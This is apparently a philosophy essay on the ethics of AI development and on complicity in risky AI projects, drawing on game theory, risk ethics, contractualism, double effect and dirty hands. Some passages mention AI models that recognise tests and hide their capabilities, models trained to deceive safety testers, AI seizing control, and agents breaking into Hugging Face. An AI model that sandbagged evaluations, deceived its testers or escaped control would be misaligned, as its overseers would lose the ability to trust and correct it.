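Game theorists describe such situations with the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both do worse than if they had cooperated. Suppose two companies can each race or hold back, and the numbers measure how good each outcome is for them.

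| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. An agreement would help both, but only if it were enforceable, because each would gain by breaking it.

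This explains why selfish companies race. Most AI companies, however, say they are racing for humanity's benefit, and that changes the game. Suppose both care only about avoiding catastrophe. The risk is 2% if they both hold back, 20% if one races alone, and 15% if both race, because two competitors at least learn from each other's safety research. Neither company now wants to race against one that is holding back. If r is the chance that B races when A holds back, and B will certainly race if A does, A should race only if

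15 < 20r + 2(1 − r), so r > 13/18, or about 72%.

Critics say the companies themselves have made r high. When company A races because company B might, B becomes more confident that A won't stop, and races harder. A can then cite B's racing as evidence that it was right. The front-runners also show everyone else what works. Many researchers had played with the idea of training a model to reason at length before answering, but competitors invested heavily in it only after OpenAI released a model called o1 in 2024. Some critics guess that if the three leading companies had stopped, everyone else would have needed five to ten more years.

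Parfit's point about sets of acts applies more clearly here than it did to the economist, because the competitors are all actually building AI. If together they cause a catastrophe that no single company could have prevented by stopping, each can truthfully say that it made no difference, just as X and Y could. Kagan (2011) describes the general problem for consequentialists, which is that enough people acting in a certain way produce a bad result, yet no individual seems to change it.

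Defenders reply that some competitors would carry on whatever anyone else did. A company may want the profits, or a state the military advantage, and either might not believe the warnings. Then r is close to 100%, and a careful company in the example raises the risk from 15% to 20% by holding back. A reader of Ben and Lawrence's debate complains that they ignore this possibility. If safety-minded people won't help the most careful developer, he says, a less careful one may take the lead. He compares people who do help with the scientists of the Manhattan Project, many of whom worked on the atomic bomb because they feared that Nazi Germany would get one first. Germany was nowhere close, but the scientists couldn't have known that, and he thinks he would have joined them.

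He may be right about the scientists, but they still built a terrible weapon to beat a rival that was barely competing. Anyone who uses the argument today ought to know how far behind the rival is, whether it relies on copying the leaders, and what it would do if they slowed down. A company that races only because others do should welcome rules that bind them all and support calls for a joint slowdown. If it lobbies against such rules, it has other reasons for racing. Even a rival that will never stop doesn't justify going at full speed, since a company two years ahead could spend one of those years on testing and still be in front.

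## May a collaborator expose others to a danger they have not accepted?

Even a company that spends a year of its lead on testing endangers billions of people who never agreed to the race. The economist would also endanger people without their agreement, though on a smaller scale. Suppose the government grants her the year of testing after all, which cuts the risk of catastrophe to 1%, and the project now saves an expected 8,000 lives. Suppose also that a neighbouring country buys its medicines through the same supply system, and that 200,000 of the million deaths in a catastrophe would happen there. The neighbours gain nothing from the plan, and nobody has asked whether they accept the risk.

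A consequentialist adds the expected deaths of people who have not accepted the danger to everyone else's and still approves of the collaboration. Deontologists find the case harder, because it is unclear what right a mere risk violates. A rule against imposing any risk without consent would forbid driving to the shops, since every driver slightly endangers pedestrians who never agreed to it. But if only actual harm is wrong, a man who fires a gun into a crowd and misses everyone has done nothing wrong.

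According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), deontologists have only recently begun to ask how their rules apply when nobody knows whether an act will break them. Some think the strictest rules forbid only harm that we intend, as an end or as a means, so a good enough result may justify merely risking harm. Others forbid using people's bodies, labour or talents without their consent. Neither rule condemns the economist, because the neighbours' deaths would be an accident and the plan doesn't use the neighbours to save anyone. But the neighbours surely have some complaint, even if nobody is using them.

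### Fair exchange

Some of the difficulty comes from the word "risk", which can mean an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, or the average harm to expect (Hansson 2004, *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*). For the neighbours, the probability of catastrophe is 1% and the average harm is 2,000 deaths, but we can't tell from either number whether anyone may impose the danger on them.

Sven Ove Hansson argues that everyone has a prima facie right not to be put at risk by others, meaning a right that holds unless something overrides it. A fair system of risk-taking can override it if the system benefits each person who bears the risk. Driving meets this condition because, although traffic puts pedestrians in some danger, they eat food that came by lorry, they can call an ambulance, and many of them drive. A gunman who fires into a crowd violates the right even if he misses, because a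 system that allowed this would not benefit the people in the crowd.

To apply the test to the health project, suppose the economist's country has 50 million people and its neighbour has 20 million. After the year of testing, the plan prevents 18,000 deaths, all of them in the economist's country.

| Per 100,000 residents | Deaths the plan prevents | Expected deaths from catastrophe | Net result |
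|---|---|---|---|
| Economist's country | 36 | 16 | 20 fewer deaths |
| Neighbouring country | 0 | 10 | 10 more deaths |

People at home gain more from the project than they risk, but their neighbours bear a risk and gain nothing. The project therefore violates the neighbours' right, even though it saves lives overall. The government could fix this by sharing the benefits. If the AI also improved the neighbours' hospitals and prevented more than 2,000 deaths there, they would gain on balance. That might still not be enough, because Hansson asks for a fair system, and the deal would hardly be fair if the neighbours were barely better off while the home country kept nearly all the benefits.

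His condition may also allow too much. Suppose a country picked a few citizens by lottery each year for fatal medical experiments, and the discoveries cut everyone's chance of dying by more than the lottery added. Everyone would have the same chance of selection and would gain in expectation, but few of us would accept such a system. To exclude it, we need the separate rule against using people's bodies without their consent.

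### Could anyone reasonably object?

Contractualists, most famously T. M. Scanlon, hold that an act is wrong if we could not justify it to others on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen 2019) explains that whether we can justify an act in this way depends on how strong an objection each individual can make, and that contractualists disagree deeply about when to judge those objections. "Ex ante" contractualists judge them before anyone knows the outcome, and "ex post" contractualists judge them afterwards.

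Suppose a vaccine would spare a million children a week of painful illness but kill one of them, and nobody can tell in advance which one. Beforehand, each child would avoid a week of illness by taking a one-in-a-million risk of death, and most parents would accept that. Afterwards, one child has died so that the others could each avoid a week of illness, and her objection to the vaccine is stronger than any objection another child could have made to going without it. The ex ante view therefore allows the vaccine, while the ex post view seems to forbid it, along with air travel and many other activities that occasionally kill bystanders.

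Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante view. On this view, we should satisfy the strongest individual claim, where each person's claim depends on what she can expect to gain or lose. In the health adviser case, an average resident at home gains 20 chances in 100,000 of staying alive and a neighbour loses 10, so the project may go ahead. But if the neighbouring country had only 5 million people, each of them would lose 40 chances in 100,000 from the same 2,000 expected deaths, and their claim would be stronger than the average resident's. A heart patient whom the project would probably save has a stronger claim still. The view takes into account how thinly a danger is spread, which the total number of deaths does not show.

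*On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that the view has implications most people who reject consequentialism would find very hard to accept, and recommends judging ex post instead. Judging ex post doesn't obviously help the neighbours. A neighbour who dies in a catastrophe loses no more than a patient who dies because the plan didn't go ahead. Some patients will almost certainly die without the plan, while there is a 99% chance that no neighbour will die because of it. So both the ex ante and ex post versions of contractualism can allow a project that Hansson's condition forbids.

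Even if the neighbours must put up with the risk, they may have a right to compensation if they are harmed. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view can't explain this right. If the neighbours had no valid objection beforehand, it is hard to see what the government would be compensating them for. Money would be a poor remedy here anyway, since the dead can't receive it and a government whose hospitals had collapsed might have none to pay. The neighbours would do better to insist on their share of the benefits in advance.

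*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes that we discount objections by the objective chance of harm, not by the chance that our evidence suggests. The economist's 1% is an estimate from evidence. On this view, if a hidden flaw made the AI certain to fail, the neighbours' objection would have full force however good the test results looked. That may be the right account of what they could complain about, but the economist can't use it to decide, because she wouldn't know about the flaw.

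The alternative also affects what the neighbours can reasonably reject. Suppose the government had refused to wait, and either the economist would run the project at a 3% risk or her rival would run it at 4%. The expected number of deaths would be 6,000 under her and 8,000 under him. The neighbours would have good reason to object to the project and also to hope that she ran it.

### Häggström's taxi

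In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) asks us to imagine a taxi carrying you and your two closest relatives towards a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car, and you would decline. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was then about to decide whether to release GPT-5. Nobody could reliably estimate the risk that GPT-5 would seize control from humans, eight billion lives were at stake instead of four, and Altman, unlike the driver, had not asked the people at risk. Häggström thinks each of these differences gives Altman a stronger duty of restraint.

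Häggström's point about the missing consent is sound. His point about the larger stakes is less clear, because a useful AI also offers far more than the five minutes the driver would save, and someone who expects it to cure most diseases may think the benefit has grown as much as the danger. OpenAI released GPT-5 and the world survived, but this doesn't refute Häggström, because a driver can be reckless without causing a crash.

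Häggström accepts that some risks are too small to matter. He wouldn't condemn a release just because a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means 8,000 expected deaths, since multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous harms leads to well-known puzzles. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the largest extinction risk a person would accept from AI their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2%, partly because AI might save us from other disasters. Häggström doesn't give his own figure but, like Carlsmith, thinks the current risk is at least 10%. He also warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, because 35 releases that each carried an independent 2% risk would more likely than not lead to human extinction.

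Häggström places the burden of proof on the companies and doubts that their tests can meet it. Testers can't try every situation a model will face in use, and a clever enough model may recognise a test and hide what it can do. The testers also have to work with a system that nobody has yet shown to be safe. The economist should worry about this, because her 1% figure depends on the year of testing being effective.

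Häggström borrows a dilemma about consent from Hansson. If everyone affected has a veto, almost no large project can go ahead, but if they don't, some people can't opt out. He therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. Such elections would not give the neighbours a say, because they can't vote in the economist's country. Their own government would have to agree on their behalf, much as Häggström hopes that binding international agreements will follow regulation in the United States.

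He concludes that it is "morally impermissible" for the companies to keep building more powerful AI without meaningful guarantees that it won't kill us all. This conclusion depends heavily on his estimate of the risk, which he does little to defend. He is also judging the companies' policy, and doesn't discuss an employee who joins to make that policy safer.

### The Trinity test and GPT-4

Häggström cites a precedent from July 1945, when the United States exploded the first atomic bomb in the Trinity test. Some physicists had feared that the heat might start a chain reaction in the air and burn up the atmosphere. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the view that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to take that risk. Three physicists later wrote up the calculations. They deliberately overestimated the danger wherever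 the facts were uncertain, and still found that heated air would lose energy faster than nuclear reactions could supply it. But they ended the paper by calling further work highly desirable.

Häggström sees a parallel in the safety section of OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which concludes that the model probably can't yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, and then calls for further research. He says that in both cases the people in charge went ahead without being sure.

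The parallel is looser than he suggests. The physicists' report dates from August 1946, after the Trinity test, so nobody could have ignored its last sentence before the test, although physicists had already done calculations by then. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the call for research opens a new paragraph and covers every risk on a long list, including hate speech and help with cyberattacks. It reads more like routine scientific caution than an admission of doubt about the end of the world.

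In another respect the comparison is too favorable to OpenAI. The physicists could explain why the fire would go out, but OpenAI had no theory of why a slightly better model would fail to do something dangerous. It had a preliminary test by an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, in which its model failed. Even good physicists can make wrong predictions. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) recounts that the designers of Castle Bravo, an American bomb exploded in the Pacific in 1954, expected 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout killed a disputed number of people who had no say in the test and exposed more than a thousand to serious radiation.

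The physicist Max Tegmark wants AI companies to make their own version of the Trinity calculation. In The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), he puts the probability that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity's existence at 90%. Such a figure depends on assumptions about systems nobody has built, so it can't settle the matter as the Trinity calculation could. Evidence about existing systems also goes out of date quickly. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concluded that escaping human control would require AI to combine several abilities over long periods in the real world, and that current systems could not do this. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which was far from a takeover but required several of those abilities at once.

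### When enough is at stake

Some deontologists think a ban on some kind of act can give way when the stakes are extreme. Rawling's *Deontology* calls such bans threshold constraints. A threshold deontologist may say that we must not torture an innocent person to save two others, but may do so to save a thousand. Kant took the opposite view and endorsed the saying that we should do justice even if the world perishes.

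Suppose a project must save at least 10,000 lives to justify imposing a deadly risk on the neighbours. A defender of the health project can count the 18,000 patients it saves, which meets the threshold. An opponent can subtract the 10,000 expected deaths from catastrophe, which leaves 8,000 and falls short. It is also unclear why the threshold should be 10,000 and not 7,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stranger problem. If a plan falls one life short, someone could apparently make it permissible by endangering one more person for the plan to rescue.

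Some philosophers prefer a sliding scale, on which a lesser wrong needs less to justify it. The defender will say that a risk of 1 in 10,000 wrongs each neighbour only slightly, and the opponent will reply that the government imposes that risk on 20 million people.

Permissions, like prohibitions, may have thresholds. People are normally free to take or refuse any lawful job, but they might lose that freedom if the consequences were terrible enough. An opponent of collaboration can argue that nobody is free to work for a company that may cause human extinction. A defender can argue that someone who could make extinction less likely isn't free to stay away. Both are using the theory correctly, but they disagree about whether the person's work would raise or lower the danger, and they can't use the theory to find out.

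However, a threshold argument justifies a breach only if the breach is necessary. The economist's government could offer its neighbours a share of the benefits and ask for their agreement. Unless the delay would lead to a great many deaths, the need to help the 18,000 patients doesn't excuse her from asking. She should take the post only if the government makes that offer.

### The AI's own consent

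The AI has not consented either, and nobody knows whether present systems have interests of their own. If one did, the rule against using another's labour without consent could apply to it, and the economist would be breaking that rule throughout her work. Asking the AI would settle little, because its developer has trained it to be helpful and could have trained it to say yes. It might also have a lower moral status than a person, which would make it even harder to weigh its claims against other people's. The possibility that it has interests gives her a reason not to mistreat it needlessly and to support research into the question. It is a weak reason for relaxing the tests and monitoring that protect patients and neighbours, who certainly have an interest in staying alive.

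## When does taking part make a person complicit?

Suppose the government refuses to share the benefits with its neighbours or even consult them. It runs the health project despite a 1% risk of catastrophe. A company that knows the risk supplies the AI, and the economist takes the post although she thinks the neighbours deserve a say. She may be complicit in someone else's wrong even though she didn't decide to endanger the neighbours, the project may kill nobody, and it would have gone ahead without her.

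A person can be complicit only with someone who can do wrong. If present AI systems can only simulate recognising duties, as Earp and colleagues argue, then an AI that breaks into a clinic's records is not a wrongdoer, and nobody can be its accomplice. An official who approved the break-in would be the wrongdoer, like a man who sets his dog on a passer-by. People who work with such an AI can be complicit only in what other people and organisations do with it. In this case, the government and the company are exposing the neighbours to a danger the neighbours have not accepted.

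### Joining a project and contributing to it

Kutz (2000), in *Moral Accountability and Collective Action*, observes that the worst harms of modern life mostly come from people acting together, and that one person rarely makes a difference to them. If each of us is responsible only for the effects we produce individually, nobody is responsible for these harms, since companies and governments are made up of individuals. His main example is the 1945 bombing of Dresden, in which so many aircraft took part that no single crew changed the outcome.

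Kutz argues in *Complicitous Accountability* that anyone who intentionally takes part in a collective wrong is accountable for it in some form. Each airman meant to do his share of the raid, so the raid was his act as well as everyone else's. Levine stresses in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* that Kutz still thinks causing harm matters. Someone who directly causes a harm is accountable for it in a special way, and complicity adds further accountability that comes from belonging to the group.

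In *Problematic Accountability*, Kutz extends this to contracts and employment. An engineer at an AI company would then share accountability for what the company does, even if it cancelled her own model before release. Polluters are different because they are not pursuing anything together, even though their emissions add up to a serious harm. Kutz separately discusses what he calls facilitation, which is helping others to do wrong without meaning to promote the wrong.

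Critics object that an intention which contributes nothing can't make a person liable for a death. In practice, it is also hard to decide what the collective project is. A safety researcher may think she has joined an effort to make AI safe, while an engineer she works with thinks they are trying to beat a competitor. If the company is wrong to race, it isn't clear that the researcher intends to take part in that wrong, even though she attends the same meetings and owns the same shares as the engineer.

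Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin focus more on what each person contributes. Hugo Slim's review of their book, *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin* (2013), describes the incident that prompted the book. After a medical talk in a poor, war-torn country, a young soldier asked Lepora whether he should use condoms when committing rape. She said yes, then wondered whether her answer had made her complicit in any rape he went on to commit.

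Lepora and Goodin (2017), in *On complicity and compromise*, define complicity as a secondary contribution that causes, or could help to cause, someone else's wrong. People who commit a wrong together are more than complicit, because each is a principal and bears full responsibility. Someone who pardons a wrong that is wholly in the past may be less than complicit, because the pardon doesn't contribute to it. According to *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, Lepora and Goodin set three minimum conditions for complicity. The contribution must be neither involuntary nor accidental, and the contributor must know, or be culpable for not knowing, both that she is contributing and that something is wrong with what she is contributing to.

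Beyond this minimum, complicity comes in degrees. The degree depends on how central the contribution was, how close it was to the wrong, whether anyone could undo it, and whether the contributor helped plan the wrong. It also depends on how freely she acted, what she knew, and whether she shared the wrongdoer's purpose. Reagle's *What is complicity* reports that Lepora and Goodin reserve the greatest blame for someone who knew, volunteered, made an essential contribution and shared the wrongful purpose. But a contributor can deserve blame without sharing that purpose at all, as Reagle's *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* explains.

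The two accounts disagree about people who only belong to a group or only contribute to what it does. Kutz would hold the engineer with the cancelled model accountable for the company's other products, while Lepora and Goodin would find little or no contribution to blame her for. A dealer who knowingly sells the company its chips, and has no interest in what it builds, makes a large contribution but has arguably not joined anything. Lepora and Goodin's account is more useful for judging a particular job, since people in the same company can have very different amounts of control. Kutz's account better explains why one engineer among two thousand can't excuse herself by saying her share was too small to matter. Being replaceable may not excuse a contributor either. *An ethical defense of safer supply* takes from the philosopher Gregory Mellema a view on which a man who sells a murderer his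 gun is complicit even if the murderer could easily have bought one elsewhere.

But complicity isn't always wrong. Lepora and Goodin, like MacAskill, cite Oskar Schindler, and conclude that being complicit "may be the best thing to do in a bad situation". Slim expects some readers to find this too consequentialist, but he thinks the book is mainly about when people should start asking about their own complicity. It sets a low threshold for complicity so that people recognise early that they have "a case to answer", before they are too committed to turn back. An economist who asks only after three years in the post will find it much harder to reach an unwelcome answer.

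### Formal and material cooperation

Barrera (2011), in *The nature of material cooperation and moral complicity*, credits the main Catholic principle on cooperating in wrongdoing to Alphonsus Liguori, an eighteenth-century theologian. On the usual modern reading, a person cooperates formally if she shares the wrongdoer's bad aim, and materially if she helps without sharing it. Formal cooperation is always wrong, but material cooperation is permissible if her own act is good or neutral and she has a just reason for it. That reason must be weightier the graver the wrong is and the closer her help is to it.

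*Cooperation with Past Evil* (Mominee and Bellocq, 2023) classifies cooperation by whether it is immediate or mediate, and by how remote it is from the wrong. If you help a burglar put the jewels in his bag, your cooperation is immediate, because you take part in the burglary itself. If you give him the keys to the house, it is mediate, because he still has to decide to use them. A merchant who sells wine to a man who means to get drunk is less remote from the drunkenness than the woman who stacks the shelves or the worker who picked the grapes. Theologians generally hold that immediate cooperation in a serious crime against life or justice is never permissible, even for someone who doesn't share the criminal's aim.

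People can also cooperate passively, by failing to speak or intervene when they have a duty to. Suppose a tester at an AI company discovers that a model hides what it can do, but says nothing because the release is only a week away. On this view, she has cooperated in releasing the model even though she added nothing to it.

A person can cooperate formally, not just materially, even if she dislikes what she is helping with. Thomistica's *Some Simple Mistakes about Formal Cooperation* (2012) points out that intending something isn't the same as wanting it. An engineer whose manager orders her to train a model to deceive its safety testers may hate the task and fear for her job, but she intends the deception once she sets out to deceive them.

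Flannery (2021), in *Avoiding illicit connection with evil*, argues that Liguori defined formal cooperation as cooperation that contributes to the other person's bad will, rather than as cooperation with a shared intention. If the minister has qualms about ignoring the neighbours, and the economist's good reputation helps him to overcome them, she has arguably contributed to his bad will even though she wishes he would ask the neighbours.

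### Double effect

Theologians judge material cooperation by the doctrine of double effect, which is about good acts with bad side effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that we may kill an attacker in self-defence if we intend only to save our own lives and use no more force than necessary. In its traditional form, the doctrine has four conditions:

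1. The act itself must be good or at least morally neutral.
2. The person must intend the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect must not be the means of producing the good one.
4. The good effect must be important enough to justify allowing the bad one.

A pilot who bombs civilians to break the enemy's morale fails the third condition, because their deaths are his means. A pilot who bombs an arms factory, knowing that the same number of civilians will die nearby, may satisfy it. An AI company that builds powerful models to gain influence over the industry resembles the second pilot, because it needs the models to be powerful, not dangerous. If it released a harmful model to frighten governments into regulating AI, the harm would be its means, and the traditional doctrine would forbid this however good the regulations were.

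The health project seems to meet all four conditions. Reforming hospitals is good, nobody intends a catastrophe, and a catastrophe wouldn't help the patients. The project is also expected to save more lives than are lost. But the political theorist Michael Walzer adds a requirement to minimise the foreseen harm, even if this means accepting more risk or giving up some of the benefit. Suppose the government could keep a reserve of medicines for the neighbours, which would cut their deaths in a catastrophe from 200,000 to 50,000. At a 1% risk, their expected deaths would fall from 2,000 to 500. If the reserve used up money that would have saved 300 patients at home, Walzer's condition would still require it. A consequentialist would agree, because the reserve would prevent 1,500 expected deaths among the neighbours.

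Even with the reserve, the neighbours would not have consented. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that a doctor who gives a dying patient morphine that may shorten his life needs consent from the patient or his representative, as well as a good balance of benefit over harm. So someone who satisfies the four conditions may still lack the necessary consent of the people at risk.

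Opponents of the doctrine say that people can easily move the line between means and side effects. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends seems to use his own body as a shield, yet defenders want to call his death a side effect because they admire what he did. Joshua Knobe's experiments suggest that moral judgements influence which results people consider intentional. An engineer who has already decided that her job is fine will probably call speeding up the race a side effect, whether or not it is one.

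### Four people compared

Imagine four people who contribute to the danger in different ways, though none of them wants anyone to be harmed. The first pays for the company's AI and uses it to write letters. The second is a capabilities engineer, who makes the company's models more powerful. The third is a safety researcher at the same company. The fourth is the economist, who authorises the health plan.

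| | Kutz: has she joined the project? | Lepora and Goodin: how complicit is she? | Formal or material? | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying user | Probably not; she buys a service | Barely: a tiny, distant contribution that she can stop at any time | Material and remote | Passes with an ordinary reason, such as saving time |
| Capabilities engineer | Yes | Considerably: her work is central and hard to undo | Material, unless she aims to defeat the safeguards | Needs a weighty reason; good pay is not enough |
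| Safety researcher | Yes as an employee, though her purpose may differ | Somewhat, if her work helps to sell the model or make it look safe | Material; formal if she sets out to mislead the public | Passes if she can expect to reduce the danger by enough |
| Health adviser | Yes | Heavily: she knows the risk, helps with the plan and approves it | Material, but immediate if she signs the orders | Fails if she could reduce the harm and doesn't |

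The user has little to answer for on any of the tests. The results differ for the safety researcher, who belongs to the company as much as the engineer does but may contribute far less to the danger, or even reduce it. The economist does badly on almost every test. If she signs the orders that expose the neighbours, she is taking part in the act itself, and her good intentions may not be enough to excuse her. A theologian would still have to decide whether a 1 in 10,000 risk to each neighbour is a serious enough injustice to rule out signing absolutely.

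### Dirty hands

Now suppose an epidemic breaks out, and 5,000 people would die if the economist waited a month for the neighbours' agreement. She authorises the plan without asking them, and the catastrophe never happens. Many people would say she did the right thing. They might also feel that she wronged the neighbours and ought to feel guilty about it.

Walzer gave the problem of dirty hands its modern name. In *Political action* (1973), he quotes a Communist leader in a Jean-Paul Sartre play who says he has dirty hands up to the elbows and asks, "Do you think you can govern innocently?" Walzer thinks not. He says an act of government may be exactly right in utilitarian terms and still leave the person who does it guilty of a moral wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* traces the tradition back to Machiavelli and describes a common view within it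 that people who do what is "necessary" should accept the guilt their immoral acts earn.

Critics say this is incoherent. If the economist ought to have authorised the plan, all things considered, then authorising it wasn't wrong, and she can't be guilty of it. She may feel terrible, as a careful driver does after hitting a child who ran into the road, but the feeling doesn't show that she did wrong. A consequentialist could add that even if officials aren't guilty, it is useful for them to feel guilty about such decisions, because it makes them slower to take the next one.

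Defenders answer that an act can be right overall and still wrong someone. A surgeon who misses her daughter's wedding to perform an emergency operation does the right thing, but she has broken a promise and owes her daughter an apology. We would think less of her if she said she had nothing to apologise for because the operation was justified.

This reply removes the contradiction, but it supports a weaker claim than Walzer's, because we can owe an apology without being guilty. Even so, the weaker claim implies that the economist should tell the neighbours what she did and why, offer them whatever protection she still can, and accept an inquiry into her decision. If she considers only whether the good outweighed the harm, she may see no reason to tell them.

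### The dispute over AI workers

Some opponents of the AI industry want the public to condemn and ostracise the people who work in it, including those doing safety work, and to offer redemption to anyone who leaves and blows the whistle. They argue that people morally judge other people, not abstract risks, so nobody will believe a campaigner who says that AI companies are gambling with our children's lives but stays friendly with their engineers. In their view, a decade of respectful discussion has failed, and high salaries have helped employees ignore their consciences. They say that tobacco workers face more disapproval than AI workers only because campaigners spent decades creating it.

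An engineer who works on capabilities at Anthropic replies that most people at AI companies range from ordinary people with a vague story about doing good to deeply principled people trying their best. Most don't expect their work to have the terrible effects that critics predict, so the engineer thinks they don't usually breach a duty just by taking the job. But the engineer also says that people could end the world without being evil, and accepts that many AI company employees may be negligent or wilfully ignorant, which can be a serious moral failing.

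The other side points out that ignorance is not always an excuse. If you work hard to elect a politician who then causes thousands of deaths, you bear some responsibility for helping to repair the damage, even if you believed in him. AI workers have usually heard the arguments that AI could cause human extinction, and some of their chief executives have acknowledged the risk.

On Lepora and Goodin's account, culpable ignorance is enough for complicity, so an engineer who has never seriously considered the danger can't excuse herself by saying she didn't know. But an engineer who has considered it carefully and reached the wrong answer is much less to blame, and there must be many such engineers, since well-informed people disagree enormously about the risk. The Anthropic engineer, who estimated a 25% chance that the work is a horrible mistake and immensely harmful, can't plead ignorance and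 has to argue that the other 75% justifies taking the risk.

Some critics of the companies will tell a young researcher that her work is evil but would rather not call her evil, because they think that makes it harder for her to change her mind gradually or to talk to them at all. One alignment researcher's reaction gives this view some support. The researcher, who works at OpenAI, found comparisons with Nazi officials abhorrent and said they gave him no wish to talk to the people who made them.

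Whether AI workers deserve stigma is separate from whether stigma would work. If it made the jobs less respectable, companies might struggle to replace people who refused to do them, which is one of the side effects Glover hoped for. But the people most sensitive to moral disapproval would presumably leave first, leaving companies with those who cared least. That is a good reason to criticise companies and specific decisions more than people for their job titles, at least until someone shows that stigmatising everyone in those jobs works.

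### Ethicists who ally with the companies

Ethicists who study technology companies may need a company's money, data or platform to correct the harm it does. *The AI Ethicist's Dirty Hands Problem*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that a general rule in favour of allying with these companies could defeat itself. If every ethicist allied with a large technology company, the companies would become more powerful and more respectable, and the problems the ethicists wanted to solve would remain. Companies can also employ critics to show how open they are to criticism, a practice called "ethics-washing". The article mentions Timnit Gebru, who tried to change Google from the inside and was seemingly forced out after writing about the dangers of large language models.

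The argument works against a rule that every ethicist should join. But if they all stayed away, the companies would hear less criticism from people they had reason to listen to, and the article acknowledges that outsiders risk becoming isolated and ineffective. As with Glover's scientist, the result depends on how fully we describe the act. A rule that some ethicists should join while others stay independent isn't self-defeating, and the article ends by recommending this combination, with stronger government regulation. It also usefully suggests that anyone inside a company imagine publicly challenging it and ask what would happen next.

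### Research for military use

Many AI researchers have never worked for a weapons maker, but armies may still use their discoveries. *The implicated scientist* (Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, 2026) calls such researchers "implicated subjects", Michael Rothberg's term for people who contribute to or benefit from an unjust system without controlling it or directly doing the harm. The term is meant to make researchers notice their position and ask what they can do about it, not to assign blame or guilt.

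Their evidence covers funding as well as inventions. The potential value of AI-related spending by the US Department of Defense rose from $269 million in 2022 to $4,323 million in 2023, when it made up 95% of all federal AI funding. They also cite a study of the department's grant announcements from 2007 to 2023, which concluded that the label "basic research" gives scientists moral shelter. Some programmes under that label were meant to build long-term relationships between universities and the department, or to train students for the defence workforce. A researcher who wins such a grant may never see a weapon, but she can hardly claim to be unaware of the department's aims.

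In the theologians' terms, her cooperation is usually material, mediate and remote, so a good enough reason could justify it. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia are stricter and advise researchers to avoid military money where they can. They don't seriously discuss whether some military research might be justified, for instance to defend a country against invasion. Someone who believes such research is justified will deny that there is any wrong to be complicit in.

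Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia are more persuasive about collective action. Google employees campaigned against renewing Project Maven, a contract to develop computer vision for military drones, and slowed the company's move towards military work. Google later signed a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government and military, and employees organised again. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia don't ask the same of everyone. A foreign student may risk more by protesting than a local one. A tenured professor can often influence which grants her department accepts, so she has less excuse for leaving the matter to others.

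## What would a person of good character do?

A scientist who objects to military research may have to choose between doing it and leaving it to somebody worse. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, Bernard Williams (1973) imagines George, a chemist who has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological warfare. George says he opposes such warfare. The older chemist replies that the research will continue without him, and that the job would otherwise go to a man who would pursue it with more zeal. He wants George partly because he is rather alarmed by the other man's zeal. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the research.

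George has a better excuse than Glover's weapons scientist, who would only replace someone like himself. If George takes the job, the research will probably go more slowly. Williams says utilitarians must therefore tell George to take it and also find the answer obvious, but he thinks they are wrong.

### What George would lose

For Williams, George has integrity if his actions come from the commitments he takes most seriously, which might be to a person, a cause, a career or an institution. This differs from the common use of "integrity" to mean just honesty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, much of his work is an attempt to stop moral theories from alienating people from the commitments they take most seriously.

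Williams argues that utilitarians can't make sense of integrity because they judge an act only by the state of the world that results. It makes no difference to them whether George brings that state about himself or lets a colleague do it, so George is as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does. Williams calls this "negative responsibility", and it makes George's duty depend on the colleague's plans. If the colleague were lazy, George could refuse with a clear conscience, but because the colleague is keen, George has to spend his days on weapons research. A utilitarian will say that he has already counted George's opposition to these weapons as one source of satisfaction among many, and that other things outweighed it. Williams replies that nobody can build his life around a cause and also regard it as something to drop whenever other people's plans change the calculation.

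Williams argues that a utilitarian can't excuse George from taking the job by counting the misery he would feel in it. If taking the job is right, then by utilitarian standards George's guilt about it is irrational. A utilitarian who counts irrational distress might have to approve of removing a small, harmless minority from a country because most people there are too prejudiced to bear living near them. To avoid that conclusion, the utilitarian has to ignore feelings that depend on irrational views, including George's guilt.

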